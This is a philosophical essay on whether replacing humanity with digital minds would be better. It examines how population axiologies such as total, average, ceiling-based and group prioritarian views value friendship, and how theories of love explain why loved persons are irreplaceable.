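Digital minds may have very short lives rather than endless ones. Shulman and Bostrom point out that the owner of some hardware can delete the mind running on it and immediately replace it with a copy of the newest edition. If the new mind produces more, economic pressure favours the replacement. They think that treating digital minds as companies now treat software could lead to enormous numbers of short lives, even relative to the population. These minds would be mature and able to live for a long time, but they would soon be deleted unless somebody subsidised them.

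A mind that ran at human speed, never slept and lived for a week would have 168 hours, too few on Hall's estimate to make one close friend. If it ran a thousand times faster, it would experience about nineteen years in that week, long enough to make friends and to grieve for them. Whenever a better edition came out, colleagues with the same jobs but different memories would replace its friends. Shulman and Bostrom expect competition between digital minds to push their wages down towards the cost of running them, which might leave little time for friends even at that speed.

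Shulman and Bostrom mention that death may be bad in itself, not only because it deprives someone of further life. If so, rapid turnover makes the loss worse. For the same total amount of life, a population whose members live for a week has over 4,000 times as many deaths as one whose members live for eighty years.

Love does not keep growing with the danger of losing it, or these minds would love better than anyone. Soldiers and their sweethearts sometimes married in a hurry during wartime, but few people would want a war for that reason. A little danger may help people appreciate each other, but more than that mostly leaves them bereaved.

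Shiller recommends a different future, in which designers care how well their creatures live. Shulman and Bostrom describe what might happen if owners cared mainly about output. Nobody can say which kind of designer would be in charge, and a defender of replacement would need some reason to expect Shiller's. Shulman and Bostrom also suggest that minds who face dying so young might have an especially strong claim to resources that would extend their lives.

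## How to count friendship and love in a whole population

Suppose designers like Shiller's are in charge and make digital minds that have genuine, lasting friendships. Shiller's argument then needs a population axiology to compare a world full of these friendships with a world of human ones. The simplest is the total view, which adds up how good each life is for the person living it. Friendship fits this method less neatly than pleasure does, because every friendship is part of two lives.

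### One friendship in two lives

If being friends makes Ann's and Ben's lives each better by *g*, their friendship adds 2*g* to the total. Someone who agrees with Schoeman that friends form a community with a value of its own might count only the relationship, and add *f*. She could also count both the relationship and the benefits to Ann and Ben, and add 2*g* + *f*. In a population with *F* friendships, the value of friendship is then *F* multiplied by 2*g*, by *f* or by 2*g* + *f*.

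Adding all of these amounts may count the same thing more than once. When two violinists play a duet, each enjoys playing and the music is beautiful. We can reasonably count the beauty in addition to their enjoyment, because they might have enjoyed an uglier piece just as much. It is harder to find a separate value like this in a friendship. If Ann and Ben come to trust each other more, that improves both their relationship and their lives. Unless a relationship can get better or worse while both lives stay equally good, *f* seems to count part of 2*g* again.

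Hurka's account can count both Ben's happiness and Ann's pleasure in it without double counting. If Ann were indifferent, the world would still contain Ben's happiness but would lack her pleasure. Suppose that Ben's happiness is worth 10 and that Ann's pleasure in it is worth a quarter as much. Ben may also be glad that Ann is glad for him, which adds 0.625, and she may be glad about that. The series 10 + 2.5 + 0.625 + … never passes 13.4, so affection cannot multiply the value of one happy event without limit. Hurka thinks Ben's happiness has more value from Ann's point of view than a stranger's happiness would, but it counts for only 10 here because a population axiology doesn't rank worlds from any particular person's point of view.

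The choice of formula makes no difference when we compare only the friendship in two populations, provided that a digital friendship is worth as much as a human one. It matters when we weigh friendship against other goods. If *g* and *f* are both 1, someone who counts the relationship as well as the two lives gives friendship 1.5 times as much weight relative to pleasure as someone who counts only the lives.

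### Adding friendships up

If 1,000 humans have five friends each, they have 2,500 friendships. A population of 100,000 digital minds with fifty friends each has 2,500,000. On friendship alone, an additive view therefore favours the digital minds by 1,000 to 1. Their larger population accounts for a factor of 100, and their having more friends each accounts for only a factor of ten. Fifty close friends may be more than a mind has time for, but with only five each, the digital minds would still have 100 times as many friendships as the humans.

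On the additive view, the 2,500 human friendships are worth as much beside two and a half million digital ones as they would be alone. But if the food and land that keep 1,000 humans alive could support another 100,000 digital minds, keeping the humans means giving up 1,000 friendships for every one preserved.

Judging a world by its average friendship per head is worse for humans. The digital minds have an average of fifty friends and the humans five. If both populations exist, the average is about 49.6, so by this measure the world would be slightly better without the humans, even if they used no resources.

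The total view has its own well-known problem, which also arises for friendship. It implies that a large enough population whose lives are barely worth living would be better than a smaller one whose lives are excellent. Parfit calls this the Repugnant Conclusion in *Overpopulation and the Quality of Life*. Suppose that a deep friendship is worth 100 and a casual one is worth 1. The 2,500 human friendships, if they are all deep, are worth 250,000. A million digital minds who each have one casual friend have 500,000 friendships, worth 500,000. On the additive view, their world has twice as much value from friendship, although nobody in it has anyone to confide in.

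Parfit suggested a solution he called perfectionism. On this view, a change that brings a great net benefit may still be for the worse if it destroys one of the best things in life. His example was a gradual decline in which people lose Mozart's music and eventually have only muzak and potatoes. If deep friendship is one of the best things in life, no number of casual friendships could make up for its loss. Economic competition might produce a population of minds with too little time for one another, and perfectionism would count against it.

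Perfectionism gives humanity less protection against replacement by the population Shiller wants. His creatures would have deep friendships, so replacement would not remove that good from the world. If Shulman and Bostrom are right that digital friendships could be deeper than any human ones, the best friendships would be digital, and perfectionism might even favour replacement. An opponent of replacement could answer that human friendship is one of the best things in life and digital friendship is another, so neither could make up for the loss of the other. She would then have to explain why they are different goods.

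### A ceiling on the value of friendship

Someone who thinks the two and a half millionth friendship adds less to the world than the first can't value friendships by simply adding them up. G. E. Moore's principle of organic unities, on which the value of a whole need not equal the sum of the values of its parts, allows for this view. Moore thought that a beautiful object nobody sees has little value, and so does bare consciousness, but that a person's awareness of a beautiful object has a great deal.

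Hurka distinguishes two readings of Moore's principle. On Moore's own reading, the parts keep their values and the whole has a further value, good or bad, that we have to add to theirs. On the other, the parts become more or less valuable when they come together. Moore's reading seems better for friendship. Two people have no reason to think less of their friendship when they learn that a million other pairs of friends exist, and it does them just as much good as before. A holist can accept this and deny only that every friendship adds the same amount to the value of the world.

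Hurka (1983), in *Value and population size*, defends a view of this kind about people. He observes that many of us think an increase in population has more value when the population is small than when it is already large, and he sets out principles that capture this. Here is a simple version for friendship, in which *e* is about 2.718:

*V* = 100(1 − *e*^(−*F*/2500))

The value of friendship in a world can approach but never pass 100, and the figure 2,500 sets how quickly it does so. Both numbers are arbitrary. The 1,000 humans, with their 2,500 friendships, score 63.2. The digital minds score so close to 100 that the difference appears only after more than 400 decimal places. Their advantage therefore shrinks from 1,000 to 1 to less than 2 to 1.

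Because humans and digital minds share a ceiling, human friendships add almost nothing once the digital minds exist. The value *V* also always rises with *F*, so this formula ranks worlds by their friendships in the same order as simple addition does. The shared ceiling makes replacement a smaller improvement but never a loss. That could still matter in practice if replacement did harm in other ways. Present people might reasonably refuse to bear a great loss for 37 points of friendship, even if they would have borne it for a thousandfold increase.

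Parfit (2016) objected to any view on which additional good lives have diminishing value. He argued that the badness of suffering never declines, so adding more wretched people would not matter less as their number grew. He also thought we could not plausibly claim that only good lives have diminishing value. He preferred the Simple View, on which anyone's existence is good in itself if their life is worth living, and such goodness has no upper limit.

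The same problem arises with relationships. The millionth person whose best friend betrays her suffers as badly as the first. Suppose one friendship in a thousand ends in a cruel betrayal that counts for −1. The humans lose 2.5 points and are left with 60.7. The digital minds have 2,500 betrayals and end up at −2,400, so by this count it would be better if none of them existed, even though 999 of every thousand of their friendships end well. A large enough human population would also fall below zero. A holist has to accept this result, put a ceiling on badness as well, or find some reason for treating good and bad relationships differently.

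### Separate ceilings for separate kinds

Thomas Aquinas thought that although an angel is better than a stone, it does not follow that two angels are better than an angel and a stone. Hurka quotes the remark near the start of his paper. Someone who finds it convincing might give human and digital friendship a ceiling each. The value of friendship in a world is then

*V* = 100(1 − *e*^(−*H*/2500)) + 100(1 − *e*^(−*D*/2500)),

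where *H* is the number of human friendships and *D* the number of digital ones. A world with both populations now scores 163.2, and one with only the digital minds scores 100. Keeping the humans adds 63.2, so their extinction is a real loss.

This does not imply that there should be many humans. If 3,000 people had five friends each, their 7,500 friendships would score 95, and further friendships could add at most five points. On this formula, the first few hundred people add much more variety than the last few thousand.

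How many humans to keep also depends on what else one could do with the resources. Suppose the resources for every thousand humans could instead give digital minds pleasure worth 20 points more than those humans' own pleasure. The first thousand humans add 63.2 points of friendship, so they are worth keeping. The next thousand add 23.3, still just enough, but the thousand after that add only 8.6. On these figures, the best world has about 2,000 humans.

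The result is very different if friendship is the only good. Suppose that the resources that support 1,000 humans could instead support the 100,000 digital minds, and that we can divide them freely. One per cent of the resources would be enough for 1,000 digital minds with 25,000 friendships, which bring them within a hundredth of a point of their ceiling. Digital friendship would then have almost nothing more to gain, so the best use of the other 99 per cent would be to support humans. Few people think that friendship is the only good, and pleasure and knowledge do not obviously have ceilings. But the example shows that separate ceilings for human and digital friendship do not by themselves limit the number of humans. The number is limited because digital minds would make better use of the resources to produce other goods.

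The figure of 7,500 is only illustrative, because the number of friendships needed to reach 95 is always about three times the constant under *F* in the formula. If the constant were 10 billion, eight billion people with five friends each would have 20 billion friendships and score 86.5. A defender of humanity who wants to keep billions of people has to believe that variety is still growing noticeably at the ten billionth friendship. Every friendship is different from every other, but if she therefore gives each one its own ceiling, she is back to adding them all up, and the digital minds win by 1,000 to 1.

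Friendships between humans and digital minds might count as a separate kind. If each of the 1,000 humans also had three digital friends, there would be 3,000 mixed friendships, worth 69.9 if that kind had its own ceiling. The world would lose these friendships if either population disappeared, so a holist has some reason to want humans and digital minds to live together, if they can overcome thinking at very different speeds.

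### Variety without humans

Shiller discusses variety in general, but not variety in friendship. He considers the objection that humans are worth preserving for the same reason as gorillas, giant pandas and blue whales, which add to the diversity of the world even if their lives are less valuable than ours. He accepts that something would be lost if we used all the Earth's resources to make as many identical artificial creatures as possible, however good their lives. But he thinks artificial creatures could be more diverse than humans with the same resources, because humans share a physiology and psychology and have similar goals and interests, and designers would not have to respect those limits.

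This reply is strong under the formula with separate ceilings. Suppose that designers make a hundred kinds of digital mind, and that the friendships of each kind differ from those of the others as much as they differ from human friendship. If the 2,500,000 digital friendships are spread evenly among the kinds, each kind has 25,000 and is almost at its ceiling, and together they score nearly 10,000. Keeping 1,000 humans still adds 63.2, but so would a hundred-and-first kind of digital mind with only 2,500 friendships, which would probably cost much less. Variety would then be a reason to keep humans only once the designers had no new kinds left to make.

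It is also unclear what makes human friendship a separate kind. If the difference is that human friends grow old, forget things and have little time for each other, designers could give some digital minds the same limits, and those minds would reach the human ceiling without any humans. If the difference is that human friends are biological, we would need a reason to think biology makes a friendship valuable in a different way. Shiller says he has trouble sympathising with the claim that natural diversity matters more than artificial diversity. He adds that humanity has done great damage to natural diversity, so we might protect it better by sustaining artificial creatures on part of the Earth and letting the rest return to nature.

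An opponent could argue instead that if human friendships became rare, each might be more precious, as a violin by Stradivari is. Bradford, in *Uniqueness, Intrinsic Value, and Reasons*, objects that if rarity made a violin better, we would have some reason to destroy the other 650 or so Stradivarius instruments to improve the last one, and she thinks we have no such reason. Likewise, if rarity made friendships better, we would have some reason to break up most of them to improve the rest. A ceiling does not have this result, because every additional friendship still adds at least a little value. Bradford thinks uniqueness matters because it gives us reasons to preserve what exists, which is separate from how much value a world contains.

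In his last reply on diversity, Shiller concedes that keeping "a token number of human beings" in small communities would be in the spirit of his proposal. If preserving a species is valuable in itself, he doubts that it matters whether more than a token number survive, and he cites Hurka's paper in support. This agrees with the formula as long as the constant is small. He does not say how many people he means, but a few villages would have far fewer friendships than a population of 10 billion.

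### Dividing the resources

Shulman and Bostrom favour a compromise in which humans keep 0.01 per cent of the resources, which would leave room for many people. They think that from an ordinary human perspective this might be more than 90 per cent as good as having everything, since digital minds would make the world astronomically rich. If total resources grew ten-thousandfold, for example, 0.01 per cent would equal everything that humanity has now.

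Shulman and Bostrom do not claim that this division is the best in itself. People might accept it because their own moral theory could be wrong, because several moral theories deserve some weight, or because compromise avoids conflict. A utilitarian who was certain of her view would have only the last of these reasons to give up the final 0.01 per cent. They think the harder problem is to maintain the arrangement once digital minds greatly outnumber its human beneficiaries. They defend the arrangement by comparing it to the support societies already give to disabled people, white rhinos and the British royal family.

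The philosopher Frank Hong has tried to show that a division of roughly this kind would be best, and not just prudent. In Hong (2024), in *Group prioritarianism*, he starts from the prioritarian idea that a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is. Ordinary prioritarianism does not protect humans, because creating a new happy being always adds something to the total. Suppose that we measure the value of each life by the square root of its well-being, and replace one human whose well-being is 1 with ten digital minds whose well-being is 100. The value rises from 1 to 100. Hong therefore applies the idea to groups. The value of a population is

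*O* = *g*(*w*ₛ) + *g*(*w*ₕ),

where *w*ₛ is the total well-being of the super-beneficiaries, *w*ₕ is that of the humans, and *g* is a function that rises more slowly the more well-being a group already has. (This *g* has nothing to do with the value of a friendship to one friend.)

Suppose each unit of resources produces 1,000 times more well-being in super-beneficiaries than in humans, and *g* is the square root. If humans get *x* per cent of the resources and super-beneficiaries get *y* per cent, the best division makes √(1000*y*) + √*x* as large as possible. That sum is largest when *y* is 1,000 times *x*, so humans should get 1/1001 of the resources, or about 0.1 per cent, as Hong says. If digital minds were 10,000 times as efficient, the human share would be about 0.01 per cent, which matches Shulman and Bostrom's figure. If all the resources now support eight billion people, 0.1 per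 cent of them would support eight million, and 0.01 per cent would support 800,000. If *g* is a logarithm instead, humans should get exactly half the resources, however efficient the digital minds are. Hong gives no independent reason for preferring one function to another, though in the first example the choice changes the human share from about 0.1 per cent to 50 per cent.

The square root also protects humans less than Hong suggests. He imagines that all the universe's resources would support 100 humans, and that ten super-beneficiaries replace each human, one by one, until none is left. He intends his theory to show that at some point the replacements make things worse. But 0.1 per cent of those resources would support only a tenth of a human. With one human left, the value is √99,000 + 1, or about 315.6. With none left, it is √100,000, or about 316.2, so replacing the last human is still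 an improvement. Hong admits that 100 is an underestimate, and with larger numbers some humans would survive. But the more efficient digital minds become, the larger the universe has to be for his theory to favour keeping any humans.

The theory's verdicts also depend on what counts as a group. If each individual is a group, Hong's theory becomes ordinary prioritarianism, and if everyone belongs to one group, it becomes something like the total view. Hong suggests drawing the lines where they help to explain large differences in well-being, as the line between humans and super-beneficiaries would. Splitting a group can also raise the total. On the square-root version, a group with well-being of 1,000 has a value of 31.6, but two groups with 500 each have a combined value of 44.7. A government could then improve the world by oppressing bald people just enough to make them a separate group.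 To rule this out, Hong adopts a principle on which worlds with different groups are incomparable, so creating a new group makes the world neither better nor worse. He admits that this holds even when the new group is oppressed.

The principle supports opponents of replacement more strongly than the square root does. On Hong's view, people have no reason to create a group of super-beneficiaries. But if they do create one, a world in which humans then die out is worse than one in which they survive with a share of the resources. The two worlds can be compared because the human group has existed in both.

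Hong's theory depends only on how much well-being each group has, not on friendship, so a hedonist could accept it. Friendship counts only as far as it makes people's lives better, and humans receive some protection because they are the worse-off group, whatever their friendships are like. The theory also gives relational goods less weight than separate ceilings do. If digital minds turned out to be unable to love, then on the formula with separate ceilings humans would add a kind of good the world would otherwise lack. On Hong's formula, digital minds would just have somewhat less well-being, and the human share would rise a little.

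### Past and distant friendships

Suppose that 10,000 people, with five friends each, lived before the 1,000 in the example. If their 25,000 friendships count towards the human ceiling, human friendships were already worth 99.995 before anyone now alive was born. Keeping the 1,000 humans would add less than 0.003 instead of 63.2. Humanity would already have contributed nearly all it could to the variety of the world, and its extinction would not undo that contribution.

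This does not happen on Hurka's version of the view. Hurka assigns a value to the population at each time and then adds up the values over time, as Grill (2015) explains in *Mänsklighetens undergång ur ett befolkningsaxiologiskt perspektiv*, a Swedish paper on the badness of human extinction. Each year's friendships are counted separately, so the 1,000 humans would add 63.2 this year and another 63.2 next year, and extinction would be a loss in every year that followed. The philosopher John Broome takes the other approach. On Grill's reading, he believes that earlier people contributed more to the value of humanity's existence than later ones do, and that so many people have lived that this value is already complete.

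Grill sees advantages in Hurka's method but does not think it works. The method assumes that a life has a definite value at each moment and that these values add up to the value of the whole life, which many philosophers deny. The assumption seems at least as doubtful for friendship. When two friends make up after a ten-year quarrel, the reconciliation may be worth more because of those years, and we cannot tell how much by looking at the day it happened. Hurka's method also seems to imply that a population can improve when people with below-average well-being die, even if somebody could have saved them. Hurka was aware of this problem, but Grill does not think he avoided it. Grill concludes that the badness of extinction cannot lie only in lost well-being, because extinction ends humanity's existence.

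Hong's theory has a similar difficulty with the past. He wants it to explain why a historically oppressed group should receive reparations even after its members have become as well off as everyone else, so a group's total has to include the well-being of its dead members. This makes the human total large already. Demographers estimate that roughly 100 billion people have lived. If their lives were as good as future human lives would be, digital minds are 1,000 times as efficient, and *g* is the square root, then the best human share is zero unless the remaining resources could support more than 100 trillion human lives. Hong could leave out the dead, but then he would lose his explanation of reparations.

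Many philosophers think it absurd for the value of continuing humanity to depend on what happened long ago. Parfit made this objection to the average view. If the ancient Egyptians had been happier than anyone could be again, having children today would lower the average, so we would have to study Egyptology to find out whether to have them. The blog post *How important is population ethics* (2014) describes the reverse case. If most people in the past turned out to have been much more miserable than we thought, adding miserable people now could make the world better, as long as their lives were even slightly less bad than the average.

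Hong replies that history should affect how we distribute benefits, since reparations are for past injustice, not present need. This is a good answer when one group has wronged another, but it does not seem to apply to friendship. Suppose archaeologists found clay tablets showing that the Sumerians had far more close friends than we thought. On a ceiling that includes the past, the discovery would weaken our reasons to keep humanity going, but nobody would think it was relevant. Hurka's method avoids this example because the Sumerians' friendships belong to another time, but it does not avoid a similar one in which astronomers discover friendships very like ours on a planet near another star. On the additive view, neither discovery would matter, since distant friendships add the same amount whatever we decide.

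The size of the past also makes it harder to be a holist at all. Tarsney and Thomas (2020), in *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds*, show that when enough people exist whom our choices do not affect, many non-additive theories have the same practical implications as some additive one. On the average view, for example, if *N* people have lived with an average well-being of *a*, adding *n* people with well-being *w* changes the average by *n*(*w* − *a*)/(*N* + *n*). When *N* is enormous, this is very nearly proportional to *n*, so each new person changes the average by almost the same amount. Spears and Stefánsson (2024), in *What calibrating variable-value population ethics suggests*, find that two leading theories of the kind Hurka proposed are almost the same as the total view, given plausible assumptions about how many people ever live and how well, and given that adding good lives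 still has some value.

At five friends each, the 100 billion people who have lived would have had 250 billion friendships. If a new human friendship should still add at least half as much value as the first one did, the constant in the formula has to be at least about 360 billion. At 360 billion, the curve is nearly straight over the next 20 billion friendships, and the last of them adds 95 per cent as much as the first of them. If digital friendship has its own ceiling and the same constant, the first digital friendships each add about twice as much as a new human one and use fewer resources. If a digital friendship takes a thousandth of the resources, humans become the better use of resources, as far as friendship goes, only when there are already about 2.7 trillion digital friendships. A trillion digital minds with five friends each would have slightly fewer than that.

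## Why a loved person cannot be exchanged for a better one

None of these formulas depends on who the friends are. If a digital friendship is worth as much as the friendship between Ann and Ben, exchanging one for the other leaves the total the same, but Ann would think something had changed. Philosophers of love have tried to explain why people refuse such exchanges, and their explanations bear on whether digital minds could make up for the loss of human beings.

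### Trading up

Suppose Ann loves Ben because he is kind, funny and clever. Then she meets Carl, who is kinder, funnier and cleverer. If Ben's qualities justify her love, she seems to have more reason to love Carl, and perhaps a reason to leave Ben for him. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on love calls this "trading up" and treats it as a problem about fungibility. Something is fungible if we can exchange it for something relevantly similar without loss, as we can exchange a ten-dollar bill for two fives.

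Replacing humanity with Shiller's wise, loyal and caring creatures looks like trading up everyone at once. If we love people for their wisdom, loyalty and care, we should welcome more of these qualities, whoever has them.

Plato came close to accepting that a loved person can be exchanged for a better one. In the *Symposium*, Socrates repeats the priestess Diotima's teaching that people love only the good, so a lover should move on from one beautiful body to beauty in all bodies, then to beautiful souls, and eventually to the good itself. As Grau reads her in *Irreplaceability and Unique Value*, people are repositories for goodness and beauty, and anyone who has as much of these can take another's place, much as Singer compares sentient beings to receptacles for pleasure. Pascal reached a similar view. He argued that if smallpox destroys a woman's beauty, a man who loved her for it will stop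 loving her, although she is still alive. He concluded that we never love anyone, only qualities.

### Ada and Eva

In *Irreplaceability and the Desire-Account of Love*, Kreft (2022) imagines that somebody offers the parents of a small child, Ada, another child, Eva, in exchange. Eva has every quality they value in Ada, and she also sleeps better. The parents know that Ada would go to a family where she could flourish, and that she is too young to realise what is happening. If they accepted because Eva compared well with Ada, we would doubt that they loved Ada. Loving parents might still give up a child, with broken hearts, for other reasons, such as believing that she would do better elsewhere.

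Eva could not compensate for Ada's death either. Kreft uses "compensation" to mean cancelling a loss, so that we are as well off as before in every relevant respect. A new copy of a lost book can compensate us fully, or only partly if we had written notes in the margins of the old one. But if Ada died and her parents adopted Eva, nobody would expect them to stop grieving, or to grieve less in proportion to how many of Ada's qualities Eva had. Coming to love Eva might help them live with their loss, but would not cancel it.

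Kreft thinks that a theory of love has to explain both grief and guilt in such cases. Ada's death would injure her parents in a way it would not injure strangers, even strangers who agreed that the world had lost something irreplaceable. If her parents accepted the exchange in a moment of confusion and later learned that Ada was better off with her new family, they would probably still feel that they had wronged her. Since they hadn't harmed her, they must feel guilty about having thought of her as replaceable.

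### An exact duplicate

Ada's parents would not accept a better child in her place, and they might also refuse an exact duplicate. Grau asks us to imagine that a close friend is about to leave for a planet just like Earth, where she will lead the same life she would have led here. An exact duplicate of her will take over her job and her friendships on Earth. Most people would find this disturbing, even though the duplicate has all their friend's qualities. Similarly, if you were the one leaving, and your friend didn't mind because she would have your duplicate, you might wonder whether she had ever loved you.

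Parfit thought it was a mistake to love a person but not a replica of them. *Love and History* (Grau 2010) quotes his example of Mary Smith, who uses a machine to make a replica of herself. Parfit said that if he had fallen in love with Mary Smith, he ought to love the replica too, since the replica had the same kind of body and was fully psychologically continuous with the woman he loved. Digital minds might often have to choose whether to love a replica of someone they love.

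But Parfit's view does not help the replacement argument much. He denied that Mary Smith's identical twin could simply take her place once he had loved Mary for months or years. Mutual love involves a shared history, which a replica of Mary would remember, or seem to remember, but her twin would not. Shiller's artificial creatures would be in the twin's position, because they would be new people with no memories of a life with us. So an opponent of replacement needs to show only that a different and better person is no substitute for a loved one, which is a weaker claim than that a duplicate is no substitute. Parfit accepted something close to the weaker claim.

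### What makes her irreplaceable

Ada's parents refuse to exchange her for Eva, but not because Eva is a worse child, so comparing the two children cannot explain their refusal.

David Velleman argues that a loved person is irreplaceable because of the worth that every person has. Following Kant, he says that things with the same price can replace each other without loss, but people have dignity, and comparing the worth of one person with that of another makes no sense. Everyone must respect a person's dignity. Love is an optional further response to the same worth, in which we lower our emotional defences and let the other person affect us. On this account, Eva cannot replace Ada because no person can replace another. This explains the guilt well, but Kreft thinks it does not explain the grief. Strangers can also acknowledge that Ada is a person, and on Velleman's account her parents differ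 from them only in seeing it vividly. Kreft compares this to the difference between witnessing a car crash and reading about one, whereas losing a child is more like being in the car.

Niko Kolodny thinks that to love someone is to believe that one has a valuable relationship with her, such as friendship or parenthood. On this view, Ada's parents have a history with Ada and none with Eva, so it doesn't matter which child sleeps better. But parents who lose one child and later have another may have an equally valuable relationship with the second. If the relationship's value is what counts, the second child should make up for the loss of the first, and obviously she doesn't. Kreft allows that the new relationship might make up for the loss of the old one, but not for the loss of the child. Kolodny could answer that the parents valued one relationship in particular, but he would then need to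 explain why relationships are irreplaceable, which seems no easier than explaining why children are.

Nozick used his idea that lovers form a "we" to explain why they don't leave each other for someone better. If Ann left Ben for Carl, she would destroy something she identifies with, and so part of herself. Neera Badhwar objects that on this view Ann could never leave Ben, whatever he became, which sounds more like addiction than love.

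Harry Frankfurt holds that love is unconditional care for someone, not a response to her value. Her well-being becomes one of the lover's final ends, something wanted for its own sake. If Ada's parents want Ada to flourish for its own sake, then Eva's flourishing is not what they want. This explains their grief but not their guilt. On Frankfurt's view, parents could love a child whom they thought had no value. Such parents would act against their own ends by accepting the exchange, but it is hard to see why they should feel guilty towards the child.

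Robert Kraut (a different philosopher from Richard Kraut, who reviewed Hurka's book) compares love to a proper name. Saul Kripke argued that a name refers to its bearer because a chain of past events connects them, not because the bearer fits a certain description, as many philosophers used to think. Grau gives the example of someone whose only belief about Chubby Checker is, falsely, that he wrote "The Twist". That person still refers to Chubby Checker when using his name. A name also doesn't pass to someone else who happens to be exactly like its bearer, whereas the word "stapler" applies to anything that fits the description of a stapler. Kraut thinks love is tied to a particular person, as a name is. Ann may have begun to love Ben for his jokes, but her love doesn't transfer to somebody funnier. It can survive changes in him, although Kraut accepts that no love would survive every change.

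A sceptic may ask why we should attach ourselves to people in this way, since any reason Ann gives for loving Ben could also apply to someone else. Grau concludes that such attachments are neither rational nor irrational. They are a basic part of human life, and many of our reasons depend on them. He compares them to concern for oneself. A woman can't say why it matters to her that she goes on living, rather than someone just like her, but we don't think her unreasonable. Grau (2015), in *L'amour*, adds that the Liberty Bell is irreplaceable because of its history, whereas a loved person's history matters because she does. Her history still distinguishes her from any duplicate.

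Kreft keeps Velleman's idea that persons are irreplaceable and adds that to love someone is to want an open-ended "deep conversation" with her, in which each tries to understand how the other sees the world. The conversation doesn't have to involve words. Parents can have it with a baby by throwing her in the air and catching her, or by looking at a beetle with her in the grass. Ada's parents would feel guilty because they recognise her as a person, and they would grieve because they wanted to continue this conversation with her. The account may be too strict, because it implies that a woman who visits her cranky grandfather and worries about his health, but doesn't care what he thinks about anything important, does not really love him.

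These theories agree about Ada and Eva but differ in what they imply about digital minds. Velleman's and Kreft's accounts apply as readily to a digital person as to a human one. For Kolodny and Kraut, love depends on what has happened between particular people, so we have no such tie to digital minds now but could form one. For Frankfurt, love depends on whom we happen to care about. None of these theories implies that only human beings can be irreplaceable.

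### Loving someone for her qualities

One could also deny that loving people for their qualities leads to exchanging them for better people. Lewis, in *The aesthetics of coming to know someone*, compares love to the appreciation of a record. Someone who has played an album until she knows it by heart may hear from a reliable critic that another is more soulful. This gives her a reason to listen to the other album, but not to like her own any less.

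Lewis argues that the qualities that justify love are fine-grained, and that we usually discover them by spending time with a person. Saying that Ben is funny tells us very little. Perhaps he has a dry manner and notices pomposity at once, but never mocks people with less power than himself and knows when to be serious. Ann has learned all this over years. If a friend with excellent judgement tells her that Carl is even funnier and kinder, she may believe it, but she can't let somebody else decide whom she should love.

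Shiller's description of creatures who are wise, loyal and caring is like the friend's report about Carl. It could make us want to meet them, but it is no reason to love them more than the people we know. That might change if we lived alongside digital minds for decades. Lewis accepts that if Ann knew Carl thoroughly and found him more worthy of love than Ben, it would make some sense to call her more justified in loving Carl. He denies that she would then have to stop loving Ben. His defence works less well for the duplicate, who would be funny in exactly the way Ben is. To explain why Ann should mind that exchange, he would need to add something about history.

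### The argument against replacement

Few people think that Ada's parents should accept Eva, whatever the explanation. An opponent of replacement can build on this agreement.

1. To love someone is to value a particular person, and not only her qualities.
2. So nobody else, however good, can make up for her loss to the people who love her.
3. So new friendships cannot make up for the loss of existing ones.
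4. Replacement would put new digital friendships in the place of human ones.
5. So replacement would lose something that digital successors could not supply.

The first two steps seem right. Lewis might object to the wording of the first, and Parfit would make an exception for replicas, but neither thinks Ann gets Ben back by meeting Carl.

The third step is true of friends but less clearly true of friendship. Suppose Ben dies, and after some years Ann becomes just as close to Dora. She still misses Ben, and Dora has not made up for him. But Ann's life may contain as much friendship as before, which is what an objective list theorist would measure. Kreft draws this distinction between losing a relationship and losing a person in arguing against Kolodny. On an additive population axiology, Ann has recovered. An opponent of replacement can object that this leaves something out, and I think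 she would be right. But the thing left out is Ben, and friendship's place on a list of goods does not explain why he in particular matters.

### Irreplaceable to whom?

The move to the fifth step is harder to defend. Something can be irreplaceable to the people who love it without being worth much to the world. Grau points out that a child's crude drawing may have little value in itself. Her father may still treasure it for its own sake and refuse any other drawing in its place. If it burns, he suffers a loss that nothing can make up for, but the world is hardly any worse. He would let it burn to save a stranger's life. Losing something irreplaceable is therefore not always a large loss, so replacing humanity could involve such losses and still be better overall.

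The friend who leaves for another planet shows the gap even more clearly. She and her duplicate are both alive and well, so the universe contains one more good life than before. But the people she left behind have lost her. Their loss is real, but it does not make the world worse from an impersonal point of view, and Shiller's argument relies on that kind of value.

An opponent could reply that people are not like drawings. When a stranger dies, most of us think the world has lost something, and Kreft calls this objective irreplaceability. Kieran Setiya's "Love and the Value of a Life" (2014) offers one way to connect it with love. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he thinks someone's humanity justifies loving her. On this view, Ada's parents do not need to find anything special in her to justify their love, because Eva and every other child are human too. Love would then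 reveal a worth that everyone has, including people whom nobody loves.

Velleman appeals to a person's rational nature to justify love. Setiya appeals to their humanity instead, because some humans may lack a rational nature and some persons may not be human. Even if being human is enough to justify love, something else might be enough too, so Setiya's view doesn't by itself favour humans over digital minds, who would be persons without being human. Suppose Ann has a digital friend who has sat up with her through her worst nights. It would be strange to tell her that she has a reason to love any human stranger but none to love him.

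If each person has an incomparable worth, perhaps nobody can say that a world of digital minds would be better than a world of humans. But then nobody can say that it would be worse either. We also couldn't criticise people who burn cheap fuel and leave their descendants with worse lives, because different people would have been born under a more frugal policy. Most of us think we can compare how well the two possible sets of descendants would live without ranking their worth as persons. If so, Shiller can compare humans and digital minds in the same way.

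Digital friends would also be irreplaceable to one another. Suppose digital minds replaced humanity a century ago, and someone now proposes to delete the digital friends Mira and Theo to make room for humans whose lives would be even better. Mira could object using the same five steps. The argument applies to whoever already exists, so it also counts against deleting digital minds whenever a newer version comes out. The new minds would have friends too, but that would not comfort the friends who were separated.

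### People nobody loves yet

Shiller's proposal would not take anyone's friend away. Almost everyone now alive will be dead in a hundred years or so, and Ann will lose Ben, or he will lose her, whether their successors are human or digital. Under gradual replacement, human friendships would run their course and no new ones would follow. The argument's fourth step refers to putting digital friendships in the place of human ones, which wrongly suggests that somebody would break the human ones up. Losing the company of younger people might well harm the last humans, but that is a separate harm from losing a friend.

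Nobody yet loves the people whom replacement would prevent from existing. If love attaches to a person through a shared past, as Kraut and Grau think, we can't love any particular human who might be born in 2200, since nobody has met them or could even name one. A couple who wait until spring to try for a baby will have a different child from the one they would have had in winter, but no one thinks they have exchanged one child for another. Once the child is born, they wouldn't exchange her for anybody. The same would be true of a couple who brought up a digital child.

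Kreft's point about guilt might suggest that if it is wrong even to think of a person as replaceable, someone who weighs humanity against digital minds wrongs us all. This would be a fair complaint against anyone who proposed to kill or neglect living people because better ones were available. But a couple who wait until spring to conceive because they will have more money then are comparing how well two possible children would live, and they don't wrong either child. Shiller's comparison between future generations is similar. Nobody in it is in Ada's position, though some people may find it insulting.

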